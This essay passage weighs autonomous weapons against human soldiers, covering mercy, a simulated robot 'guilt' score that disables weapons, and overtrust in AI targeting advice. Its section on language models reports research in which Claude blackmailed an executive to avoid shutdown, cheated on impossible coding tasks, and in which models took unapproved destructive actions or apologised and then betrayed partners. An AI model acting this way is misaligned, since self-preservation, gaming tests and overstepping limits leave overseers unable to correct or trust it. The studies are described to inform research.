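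Emotion can also affect how people set up a weapon before they switch it on. An official who is furious about an attack could lower the threshold for classifying people as fighters from seven to six, and the machine would then apply the lower threshold to everyone in Christo's town. Heller expects the people who program and activate weapons to feel less stress and anger than those in combat, because they are far from the fighting and have time to think. This is plausible for fear, which usually fades with the danger, but anger at an enemy can last for years and could still influence people as they program the weapon.

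### Can machines apply the law as well as soldiers?

Heller thinks that most of the law of war requires much less than the human understanding critics often say it needs. The law sorts people into categories such as combatant and civilian, or fighting and surrendering, usually by what an observer can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he does not intend to fight. If he wants to surrender, he has to show it, for example by raising his hands. Heller accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

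This account works best for a war between uniformed armies. Christo has no uniform, and the case against him consists of phone calls, posts and sightings. No camera can show why he made the calls. The account also works better for distinction than for proportionality, because nothing visible marks the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive.

Heller's main complaint is that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps anger out of his decisions. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and overloaded with information. In an army study that simulated combat, a quarter of the 2,000 soldiers hit fewer than 23 of 40 targets.

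In a reply published in 2025, Schwarz and Renic deny that critics depend on this ideal, saying that no criticism they know of assumes that people at war are even mostly good. They argue that human beings wrote the law for flawed human beings, who can at least understand what it means to kill someone. They also accuse Heller of idealising the machine. He cited one company's figure of 94.78% accuracy to show how well software recognises objects, and another company's claim of nearly 95% certainty to show that it could tell real guns from fake ones. The second claim came from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls.

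A weapon that was 95% accurate in war could still make many mistakes. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people in a district are fighters, and the weapon classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians correctly. It will flag about 48 of the fighters, but also about 48 of the 950 civilians, so half of the people it marks as targets will be civilians. The same arithmetic applies to a soldier who is right 95% of the time, so the machine's accuracy figure means little without one for the people it would replace.

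Heller's rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), centres on comparing autonomous weapons with human soldiers. He agrees that company claims deserve suspicion, and says a state should use an autonomous weapon only where it can show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation. He thinks weapons may meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but that in close fighting in dense cities they may take decades or never meet it. Machines can practise in far more situations than soldiers can, and the practice can be realistic without making them afraid of dying. Schwarz and Renic are less hopeful about such training. They say that developers often rely on limited or artificial data, and that small differences between the data and the battlefield can cause the system to make errors.

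Heller also argues that critics who think machines will never comply with the law as well as soldiers are making a prediction, and should change their minds if it turns out to be false. Critics who reject the comparison altogether, he argues, would ban a weapon even if it killed fewer civilians. This is a good challenge to anyone who objects to autonomous weapons in all circumstances. But the comparison should also include the number of attacks. If soldiers attack 100 times in a month and hit the wrong people 10 times, a machine with half the error rate that attacks 300 times will hit the wrong people 15 times, so more civilians would die even though the machine complies better in each attack.

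The evidence from 2025 and 2026 changes the third premise only slightly. Neither side in the 2025 exchange cites a trial in which machines and soldiers judged the same targets. Heller quotes the legal scholar Marta Bo as saying that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, which would make such a comparison difficult. In 2026, Shabibi found no evidence from real wars that Maven had made targeting more accurate, but Maven advises people, so its record reflects their decisions as well as the software's. Heller also mentions a Ukrainian drone that steered itself towards a man after locking on to him. This shows that the drone could follow a target, which is much easier than working out whether someone is a lawful one.

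Schwarz and Renic acknowledge that some of the weaknesses they found in computer vision may not last. Better vision would help a weapon tell a tank from a pickup truck. It would help much less with the men loading crates at the community centre, because the uncertainty is about what they are doing and why. The third premise is therefore still a forecast, and it is much more credible for warships than for people in ordinary clothes.

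### What the law permits and mercy withholds

Even if machines came to apply the law as well as soldiers do, they might still lack a soldier's capacity for mercy. Besides protecting civilians, the law forbids attacks on soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, so a soldier who refuses to shoot a prisoner is obeying the law. It permits attacks on other enemy soldiers at almost any time, even when they are asleep or undressed, but doesn't require them. A soldier who spares an enemy bathing in a river is therefore showing mercy. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, base their case against fully autonomous weapons on this freedom to hold back.

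Mercy can protect civilians too, although the debate is mostly about enemy soldiers. The commander considering the rocket launcher under the family's apartment might judge an immediate strike proportionate, and therefore lawful, and still decide to wait.

The best-known examples of mercy towards soldiers come from the philosopher Michael Walzer's book *Just and Unjust Wars*. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell admitted he was a poor shot, but he also didn't feel like shooting at a man who, in that state, was "visibly a fellow-creature". At Anzio in Italy during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German wandering about in the spring sunshine, unaware that they could shoot him. They argued about what to do and then scared him away. Walzer thinks such refusals are central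 to the moral rules of war, because the soldiers recognised that the other man's life was worth as much as their own.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a more dangerous case in his book *Army of None* (2018). In 2004 he was with a sniper team on a mountainside near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. A girl of about five or six walked a long loop around the team with some goats, and the soldiers later realised that she had been reporting their position by radio. Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards. Scharre argues that her scouting made her a lawful target whatever her age, and that a robot built to follow the law exactly would have shot her. When the team later discussed how to handle a similar situation, nobody suggested shooting a child.

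The girl's legal position is less certain than Scharre suggests. In 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that attackers should use the least harmful means available even against lawful targets, which would favour catching the girl over killing her. Shany and Shereshevsky report that important states and legal commentators largely rejected this idea. The soldiers' reaction to a small child protected her when she could not have relied on the law.

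A machine that used force wherever the law allowed would remove this extra protection. Shany and Shereshevsky consider the loss of choice even more important than the loss of compassion. As long as a person decides, the target can hope that the person will relent, out of pity or even on a whim. They connect this possibility with human dignity, which they think depends partly on people believing that their fate is not already decided.

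I doubt that the appeal to openness is a complete explanation. An autonomous weapon could spare one lawful target in twenty at random. Its targets could hope to survive, and nobody would know in advance which of them would die, but the weapon would not be merciful. Sparing someone on a whim has little moral worth beyond the life saved. Orwell's decision matters because he made it on seeing a person like himself.

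Other objections based on dignity depend more directly on feeling. Heyns (2017), a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, wrote of "death by algorithm". In one common version of the objection, a machine degrades the people it kills because it cannot value their lives. But a sniper who feels only contempt doesn't value them either, and a crew dropping bombs from 25,000 feet may never think about them. If killing without feeling violates dignity, soldiers have long violated it. Renic and Schwarz answer that people, unlike machines, are at least capable of valuing those they kill, even if they often fail to. But that capacity is worth little to someone whose killer never uses it. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how often compassion changes what soldiers do.

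Nobody has a good figure for how often soldiers hold their fire out of mercy. Heller cites statistics from the Vietnam War in which about 90% of soldiers fired at the enemy in combat, and he concludes that merciful refusals are too rare to matter much. Arkin cites a claim that only 15% of American soldiers interviewed after fighting in the Second World War had fired during an engagement, though historians have questioned how its author arrived at the number. Neither figure measures mercy, since a soldier may hold his fire because he is afraid or cannot see anyone, and a soldier who fires in most battles may also have spared someone.

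### Is mercy worth keeping?

One objection to relying on mercy is that people distribute it unfairly. Orwell spared a man who seemed similar to him, and soldiers may find it harder to see that similarity in someone of another race or religion. Scharre's team would probably have treated a grown man with a radio very differently from the girl. This is unfair to the man, but shooting the girl as well would not help him. If soldiers could lawfully have killed everyone they spared, unequal mercy still results in fewer deaths than no mercy.

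The objection becomes stronger once we consider soldiers' other emotions. A soldier who pities a child today may hate her village tomorrow, after a bomb kills his friend. Heller rightly insists on counting the biases and negative emotions that come with compassion. An army that keeps human soldiers for their mercy also keeps their rage and panic. The appeal to mercy therefore defeats the fourth premise only if mercy saves enough people to compensate for those whom frightened and angry soldiers wrongly kill, or has value apart from the lives it saves. Walzer's examples show that soldiers can be merciful, but they can't show that mercy saves enough people to make up for those wrongful killings.

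Mercy can also endanger other people. After the soldiers at Anzio scared the German away, their sergeant complained that the German's friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the German might later have murdered prisoners or Jews, and that an army whose soldiers too often refused to shoot would lose, which would be a disaster if it was defending its country against aggression.

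The sergeant's point is stronger than Heller's speculation. Any particular soldier is unlikely to commit a massacre later, but the German was quite likely to return to his unit and report what he had seen. The sergeant was also speaking for men who had not agreed to take that risk. Mercy is easier to defend when the person showing it bears most of the danger, or when there is another way to deal with the threat. Scharre's team could leave the mountainside once they knew the girl had reported them. A team guarding a crowded aid station might not have been able to leave, although it could still have tried to take away her radio.

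Engineers might also try to build in mercy as a rule. A weapon could be programmed not to fire at anyone who looks like a child, or at a lone soldier who is undressed and unarmed. The rule would apply equally to friends and strangers, and would still apply the day after a bombing. Armies already give their soldiers rules of engagement that are stricter than the law. In the 2006 survey from Iraq, just under 10% of troops said their unit modified those rules to accomplish the mission, and a machine could be less likely to do so. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a weapon designed to hold fire where the law allows force would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build one.

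A rule would have covered Scharre's girl, because many people could have predicted that an enemy might use a child as a scout. It would have been much less likely to cover Orwell's soldier, because nobody drafting instructions for a weapon would think of a man holding up his trousers, and a general ban on shooting at half-dressed soldiers would be absurd. An enemy could also learn a published rule and exploit it by sending more children with radios. An enemy could exploit human mercy in the same way, but soldiers who notice the trick can look for another response, such as moving their position or blocking the radio signal.

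Developers could instead train a machine on examples of human restraint, so that it might recognise a case that no rule mentions. Shany and Shereshevsky warn that a machine that imitates human behaviour may also learn to use excessive force out of fear, revenge or hatred. Developers could try to leave out examples of such force, but they would then have to decide which acts of restraint were wise, and people still disagree about the one at Anzio.

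The case for machines is strongest where compassion would make little difference. Even a compassionate sailor would want a gun to shoot down missiles aimed at the ship, and machines can already outperform people at tasks like recognising an incoming missile. In a town full of people without uniforms, soldiers have many more opportunities to show restraint, and a machine is much more likely to misinterpret a scene. Frightened soldiers also make some of their worst mistakes in such towns, so an army has good reason to want help from machines there, but that help doesn't have to include the decision to fire. For example, an unarmed robot could enter a community centre and find out what is in the crates inside before frightened soldiers have to go in.

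## Programming a substitute for guilt into a weapon

A soldier who kills a civilian by mistake may feel guilty and be more careful afterwards. Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech tried to make a weapon more careful without making it feel guilty. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the project's final report to the US Army Research Office, calls the result an artificial "conscience". One part of it, the "ethical adaptor", keeps a running score called guilt and takes weapons away from the robot as the score rises (Arkin and Ulam, 2009, *An ethical adaptor*). The laboratory tested it only in simulation, and *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that it was unclear whether or when the Department of Defense would use the system.

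Another part, the "ethical governor", checks each strike before the robot carries it out. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner explain that the governor permits an attack only if the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, no prohibition in the law of war or the rules of engagement applies, and the rules of engagement require the attack. The governor then searches through weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for the option that is likely to destroy the target with the least civilian harm. If even the best option would be disproportionate, the robot does not fire. In one test, a simulated drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. This assumes that the robot can tell fighters from civilians, a problem that Arkin's laboratory had not solved.

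### How the guilt score works

The adaptor starts work after the robot has fired. Using its own sensors, reports from troops on the ground and other intelligence, the robot estimates the harm it has done and compares this with the governor's prediction. It makes separate comparisons for civilian casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian property. Guilt accrues if, for any of these,

d − d̂ > t

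where d is the observed harm, d̂ is the predicted harm and t is the error the designers are willing to tolerate. If t is zero for civilian casualties, one more than predicted is enough. Guilt also accrues when operators or other friendly personnel criticise the robot.

The amount comes from a formula that Arkin and Ulam adapted from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck. The original gives the probability that a particular person will feel guilty in a particular situation. The adaptor uses almost the same expression to calculate a quantity of guilt:

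Guilt = a(β − θ), where β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄ + τ

- **a** depends on the military necessity of the mission, meaning roughly its importance. It is 1 for low necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.
- **β** is the power of the whole situation to induce guilt.
- **θ** is the robot's guilt threshold, which someone sets before the mission. A higher threshold means less guilt for the same harm.
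- **β₁ to β₄** are the amounts of four kinds of harm: friendly casualties, civilian casualties, civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows, and damage to civilian buildings beyond what it allows.
- **σ₁ to σ₄** are the weights on those four harms.
- **τ** is an adjustment that comes from the operator.

The adaptor adds each new amount to the robot's total, which can't fall during the mission unless an operator intervenes. It also sorts the robot's weapons into classes by destructive power and gives each class a limit, with the lowest for the most destructive weapons. When the total passes a class's limit, the adaptor disables that class for the rest of the mission. At the maximum, it disables all weapons, and the robot can only do work such as reconnaissance.

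### A mission with two bad strikes

In the published example, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two zones where it has orders to attack enemy fighters. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. The mission has medium necessity, and the maximum guilt is 100. Arkin and colleagues stress that they chose all the numbers arbitrarily to show that the mechanism works, and that they don't recommend them for real missions.

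In the first zone, the helicopter predicts no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings, and drops a bomb. Nearby troops then find that the bomb has killed two civilians, and the helicopter detects that a civilian building is badly damaged. The calculation is 0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75. Neither θ nor τ appears in it, so both are effectively zero.

| Harm | Weight | Amount | Guilt added |
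|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Civilian casualties beyond the permitted level | 50 | 1 | 37.5 |
| Building damage beyond the permitted level | 25 | 1 | 18.75 |
| Total | | | 57.75 |

Two people died, but Arkin and colleagues counted the excess casualties as 1 because the robot had predicted no harm and the actual level of harm was low, which they treated as an error of one step. If they had entered both deaths, the total would have been 95.25.

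The guilt total of 57.75 is over the limit for bombs, so the adaptor disables them. In the second zone, the helicopter has to use a Hellfire missile, which again harms more civilians than predicted. Guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables the remaining missiles and the chain gun, which the helicopter has not fired.

| Stage | Guilt | Bombs | Missiles | Chain gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
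| Start | 0 | Available | Available | Available |
| After the first strike | 57.75 | Disabled | Available | Available |
| After the second strike | 100 | Disabled | Disabled | Disabled |

The weapons stay disabled until people have reviewed the mission or an operator overrides the adaptor. Anyone who overrides it must explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an outside review. In the published illustration of this mission, an operator is already starting an override.

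### What the arithmetic implies

The two deaths add 1.5 points, while exceeding the permitted casualties adds 37.5. The adaptor therefore reacts mainly to error. If the governor had correctly predicted two deaths and judged them proportionate, no guilt would have accrued, because the observed harm would not have exceeded the prediction. Even if the robot accrued 0.75 points for every permitted death, it could kill 133 civilians and still have fewer than 100 points. A human pilot might well feel guilty about deaths that were foreseen and lawful.

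Because friendly casualties have infinite weight, the robot loses all its weapons immediately after a single one, but it loses only its bombs after two unexpected civilian deaths. An army would have reason to treat the two kinds of casualties somewhat differently, since it never has a lawful reason to hit its own troops, but no principle of law or ethics requires a difference this large.

A more important mission also lowers guilt for the same harm. The first strike would have added 77 points on a low-necessity mission and 38.5 on a high-necessity one. A robot that kept repeating that mistake would lose all its weapons after the second strike if necessity were low or medium, and after the third if it were high. A commander may reasonably accept more risk to civilians when more is at stake, but in practice importance may reduce guilt twice, because the importance of the target has already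 raised the number of casualties the robot may cause before any count as excessive.

Guilt also depends on the robot detecting the harm it has caused. If it mistakes civilians for fighters and repeats the mistake when it assesses the damage, it will record no civilian casualties and accrue no guilt for them. In the example, troops on the ground found the bodies, but a drone over Christo's town might have no such help. Switching to smaller weapons wouldn't solve this problem, because a chain gun could kill Christo as surely as a bomb, though it would probably kill fewer of his neighbours.

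The most obvious limitation is that guilt acts only after the harm. LaGrandeur (2015), in *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, adds that few battlefield situations are identical, and asks how many atrocities a robot would have to commit before it learned to avoid the next one. This is a strong objection to relying on a robot to learn from its guilt. Arkin and colleagues suggested that a review after each mission could produce new prohibitions for the governor, but they had not built that part. The part they did build is crude, but it avoids LaGrandeur's problem because it disables the bombs without having to recognise whether the next situation resembles the last. Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot that can lay down its arms after unexpected harm is better than one that can't, which is hard to deny if an army is going to use such robots anyway.

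### Functional guilt and felt guilt

Arkin and colleagues state explicitly that "guilt" here refers to a variable and that the robot doesn't experience anything. The adaptor has a simple form of functional guilt, a state that resembles guilt in some of its causes and effects. Harm increases it, and it changes what the agent does next. Felt guilt also hurts, and it usually comes with an understanding of who was harmed and why that matters. A more advanced machine might have some of that understanding without the pain.

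The adaptor is limited even as functional guilt. Smits and De Boeck's model links guilt to judging oneself responsible, judging that one broke a norm, thinking worse of oneself, worrying about the act, and wanting to make amends. The adaptor has a rough equivalent of judging that a norm was broken, but nothing that resembles worry or a wish to make amends.

Restraint doesn't seem to require feeling. A disabled bomb stays disabled whether or not the robot feels bad, and the robot can't make excuses to itself as a guilty soldier can. Unlike the robot, people can imagine their guilt beforehand and hold back from the first strike, though the Israeli students who expected to feel guilty were no more cautious than the others. Engineers could have the governor predict the guilt score and weigh it against attacking, which wouldn't require feeling either. Reproducing the range of human guilt would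 be harder. A soldier can feel guilty about ignoring a doubt, which is not among the adaptor's four harms. In that case, though, the robot may lack understanding more than feeling.

There is also a moral reason not to make a weapon feel guilt. LaGrandeur points out that a machine that really felt guilty could suffer, and might even destroy itself. That suffering would be hard to justify if a number could restrain the weapon just as well.

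Feeling guilt matters more for repairing harm. A robot can report its mistake, and an army can compensate a family, without anyone feeling guilty. But an apology is supposed to express regret, and a robot that feels none can only produce the words. Although many human apologies are insincere too, a family can ask a commander for a sincere one, and a machine's apology might give the commander an excuse not to apologize.

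*From Apology to Action* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents played a game of cooperation and betrayal. Agents often spoke of rebuilding trust and then betrayed their partner again. After profiting from a betrayal, GPT-5.5 paid its partner compensation in 29 of 30 trials, and mutual cooperation followed every time. Gemini paid in only 8 of 30. The experiments can't show whether the misleading apologies were deliberate persuasion, a misreading of the game or a mismatch between words and actions. An agent's record of payment and cooperation is better evidence than its apology for deciding whether to trust it again.

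The guilt score is a poor guide to blame. A robot's score could reach 100 after an accident that nobody could have foreseen, and stay at zero after a reckless strike that happened to miss everyone. People also blame each other partly in the hope that the wrongdoer will recognise the wrong, which a variable can't do. Calling the score "guilt" may nevertheless encourage people to blame the machine. In a survey by Arkin's project, 40% of respondents already held autonomous robots significantly responsible for their own lethal errors. The typical respondent was a well-educated young man who liked technology, so the figure may not apply to the public. Only the people who set the robot's threshold and decided that a building should count for 25 can answer for those choices.

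### Is compassion already in the law?

The adaptor has no variable for compassion. Arkin and colleagues admit that some people will see this as a serious deficit, and explain that psychologists had produced few models of compassion for engineers to copy. They also argue that because the law of war protects civilians, the wounded and civilian property, compassion is to a large extent "legislated" into it, and a robot that strictly obeys the law in effect shows compassion.

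This is partly true. A wounded soldier benefits from the ban on shooting him whether or not the soldier who obeys it feels sorry for him. The governor also searches for ways to reduce civilian harm, even when that harm is within the permitted limit.

But the funeral test shows that the governor's rules can't fully replace compassion. The governor blocked the attack because the enemy soldiers were in a cemetery. If they had walked home through a zone where the drone had orders to attack, the prohibition would no longer have applied. Someone who felt compassion for people burying a friend might have let them get home. Rules can't anticipate every such case, just as they couldn't have anticipated Orwell's half-dressed soldier, and LaGrandeur warns that these codes are narrow while combat situations are becoming more varied.

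Arkin himself evidently doesn't regard obedience to the law as a complete substitute. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he hopes to add compassion, empathy and remorse to robots that care for children or elderly people.

### Emotion-like states in language models

Arkin and Ulam had to program their guilt variable, whereas language models seem to acquire emotion-like states from the text they learn from. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity on these stories and identified a distinctive pattern for each emotion, which they call an "emotion vector". The emotions include "guilty" and "remorseful". Researchers can strengthen or weaken a vector while the model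 is running, which is called steering.

Steering can change behaviour a great deal. In one test, Claude worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who was having an affair was about to shut it down. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of trials, according to The Decoder. Amplifying a "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and amplifying a "calm" vector reduced it to zero. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed desperation and about 70% of the time when they amplified it. In one example with desperation amplified, the model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text, so someone reading its reasoning could easily have missed the cause.

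These states are functional at most. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything, and they found no lasting emotional state. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, including the emotions of users and fictional characters. The adaptor's guilt, by contrast, belongs to one robot and lasts for the whole mission.

Other researchers have found similar patterns in other models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, recovered much of the structure in a version of Google's Gemma 2 that had not been trained as an assistant, which suggests that the structure comes from learning to predict text. But at least 52% of the vectors responded most strongly to text fragments that carried no concept, so a single high reading is weak evidence of anything like an emotion. *Where Do Models Find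 Happiness?* (2026) found a similar division between pleasant and unpleasant emotions in two small models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed the output of models with as few as 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

The closest thing to guilt appears in tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, the model was supposed to delete some files but lacked the tool to do so because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. Anthropic found that a pattern associated with "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered this, but the model went ahead anyway. The company later reported that a successor, Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless actions while its internal activity indicated awareness that they were transgressive. The adaptor always disables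 a weapon when guilt exceeds a limit, whereas a guilt-like state in these models is one influence among many and doesn't always prevent the action.

A stronger signal may sometimes be more effective. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a pattern associated with unsafe code, a moderate increase sometimes made misconduct more likely, apparently by introducing the idea, while a large increase made the model stop and refuse. Steering the model towards positive emotions, such as feeling peaceful or relaxed, made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Calm prevented blackmail in another Claude model, but these similar emotions made this one more careless, so an army couldn't make a model safe simply by keeping it calm. People may have a similar problem, since participants in Wahlers and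 colleagues' study behaved less ethically when they reduced their negative emotions.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the emotion vectors may merely accompany the model's representation of the situation rather than drive its behaviour, and cites a case in which steering towards desperation changed the model's tone but not the outcome. If so, a model in a simulated crisis might escalate because most crises in its training data end in escalation. A monitor looking for signs of panic would not detect this, and calming the model would not prevent it. The blackmail and cheating results are evidence that steering can change more than tone, but they don't show that it would work in a crisis between states.

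*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) came closer to Arkin's approach by adding an external guilt variable to language models. Four AI agents had to survive for 13 turns on limited power. They could share a battery or tap a forbidden grid that supplied hospitals and homes. Tapping the grid raised the guilt variable, and above a certain level the agent received a message that it felt "a strong sense of guilt" and an impulse to put things right. A second variable rewarded cooperation. When power was scarce, the two variables together cut the rate of forbidden taps from 69% to 15% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60% to 13% for Qwen 2.5. Some agents apologised or gave others power, which the paper calls spontaneous, although the message had already suggested making amends.

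Mohammadi and Yavari also tried describing the guilt system in the agents' initial instructions instead. Some agents then planned to break the rule first and make up for it later. They conclude that guilt works better when it comes after the act, but their figures support this only in part. With scarce power, Qwen averaged 20.8 violations with instructions alone and 6.9 with the guilt system, while Gemini's averages were almost the same (8.5 and 8.2). With plentiful power, both models broke the rule less often with instructions alone. Adding a memory of past guilt reduced violations in every condition, though not always below the level seen with instructions alone.

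None of these studies tested whether emotion-like states change how a language model selects or attacks military targets. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) probably comes nearest, since it steers the emotions of small models in strategic games, including an "Escalation Game" with scenarios from the video game *StarCraft*. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests language models on simulated targeting decisions, but it measures legal and moral risk, not emotion-like states. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) cites war games in which five models were all prone to sudden escalation, and suggests that acting without emotion may be a weakness in a crisis, when leaders need to imagine how their opponents see things. The war games can't confirm this because they didn't vary the models' emotion-like states.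 With Claude already working alongside Maven, a direct test would be useful. Researchers could give a model the same target file with its guilt vector strengthened, weakened or unchanged, and compare how often it recommended a strike and how often it asked for more evidence.

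## Trust in AI recommendations as a feeling and as a judgement

A recommendation from Maven, or from a language model used with it, leads to a strike only if someone acts on it. Whether anyone does depends partly on trust. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their objectives when the person is uncertain and vulnerable.

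Reliance is acting on the advice, such as confirming Christo's rating because the software scored him at seven. Reliability is how often the software is right on a particular kind of task, whether or not the analyst trusts it or relies on it. An analyst may rely on a score they distrust because the three minutes are nearly up, or check a score they trust because the rules require it.

Trust has a felt part and a judged part, which *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) calls affective and cognitive trust. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) measured the two on separate scales. An analyst's judged trust might rest on a track record, such as the system having been right in 35 of its last 40 ratings of this kind. Felt trust might be liking for a system that is pleasant to use, ease when its answer matches the analyst's own,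 or relief at not having to face a hard question alone. The feeling can be well founded if it comes from months of good advice, but a smooth interface can produce the same ease, and the analyst may not be able to tell which caused it.

Trust as a feeling probably matters most when people have little basis for judgement. *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of earlier research, argues that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for people to understand fully. Such conditions are fairly typical of a targeting cell.

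### Calibrated trust, automation bias and algorithm aversion

*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) calls trust calibrated when it exactly matches a system's capabilities and actual performance. Because performance varies from task to task, calibrated trust has to vary too.

Suppose a recognition system is right 90% of the time about whether a tank belongs to the enemy, but only 60% of the time about whether a person is a fighter. Its operator, working alone, is right 75% of the time in either case. The table shows how many correct answers they would give about 100 tanks and 100 people.

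| What the operator does | Tanks | People | Total out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Always ignores the system | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Follows it on tanks and ignores it on people | 90 | 75 | 165 |

An operator who trusts the system equally on both tasks might estimate that it is right 75% of the time. That estimate is correct on average but wrong for each task, and an operator who acts on it gains nothing from the system.

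The difference is larger when the operator and the system disagree. If each question has two possible answers and the operator's and system's errors are independent, the system will be right in three out of four disagreements about tanks, but in only one out of three about people. An operator who always defers to the system will be wrong in most disagreements about people, some of whom will be civilians.

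Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants, and algorithm aversion is relying on its advice less than its reliability warrants. The operator in the example could show both, trusting the system's recommendations about people too much and those about tanks too little. Feelings may contribute to this, because people tend to like or dislike a system as a whole, while its reliability depends on the task.

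Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that automation bias can cause errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alert, for example by not looking at a truck that the software didn't flag. Their example of algorithm aversion is the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988 after rejecting a correct identification. A single bad outcome doesn't prove either bias, though, because someone can appropriately trust a system with an excellent record and still be unlucky.

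Operators may also struggle to learn how reliable a system is. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) describes a study in which 26 people played a naval game with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. The effects of each decision became clear only later. After bad games, players often changed the timing of their attacks, although the timing of their defence had affected the result more.

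An analyst has a harder problem, because it may never become clear whether a dead man was a fighter. Holbrook and colleagues point out that accuracy is difficult to assess if an army assumes that the people it kills are combatants unless proven otherwise. Under that rule, the army could count civilians the system misidentified as correct identifications, which would improve the system's record.

### An adviser that disagreed at random

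Holbrook and colleagues tested how people respond to an adviser whose record they don't know. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students and then with 423 American adults online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

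The robot said at the start that it could process such images but might make mistakes. It did not actually process them, and it disagreed in half the rounds regardless of who was right.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
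| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, the online participants would have done better by tossing a coin.

To make the stakes feel real, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice. Participants said they took the task seriously, and their behaviour suggests the same. They were less willing to change their minds after identifying people as civilians than after identifying them as enemies. Bad advice to spare someone may therefore be more persuasive than bad advice to kill, which is somewhat reassuring, although participants often accepted both.

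Human-like appearance made little difference. Students deferred to a life-sized robot about as often when it was in the room as when it appeared on a screen. Online, participants changed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid, 68.9% with a talking machine that had no human features, and 65.1% with the same machine when it gave its verdicts in a text box. Conversation seems to have slightly increased the robot's influence, but a human face and body had no measurable further effect. Removing human-like features from military software would therefore not be enough to prevent overtrust.

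Participants trusted the robot more than it deserved, but the results don't show that they were foolish to do so. They received no feedback on their accuracy, and those online rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The robot disagreed with them in six rounds out of 12, which could in principle have made them suspicious. But a robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a typical student in about four, and few people would notice the difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people defer to an adviser whose record they don't know, but much weaker evidence that they would defer to one they had repeatedly seen fail.

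The confidence ratings are more informative about the felt part of trust. When the robot agreed and participants kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although the robot's agreement was random and gave them no information. An analyst who already suspects Christo may be similarly reassured by a score of seven. Participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed lost eight or nine points. Students who changed their answer to match the robot's were not reassured by doing so, as they had been about 49% confident in their first answer and were about 48% confident in the new one. Online participants who changed theirs gained about four points. People can evidently rely on a machine in a decision to kill while remaining quite unsure that it is right.

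Participants who considered the robot more intelligent deferred to it more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people were at least partly judging its competence and not simply conforming. However, they collected the ratings after the mission, so participants may have rated the robot as more intelligent because they had already deferred to it several times.

### West Point cadets and the public

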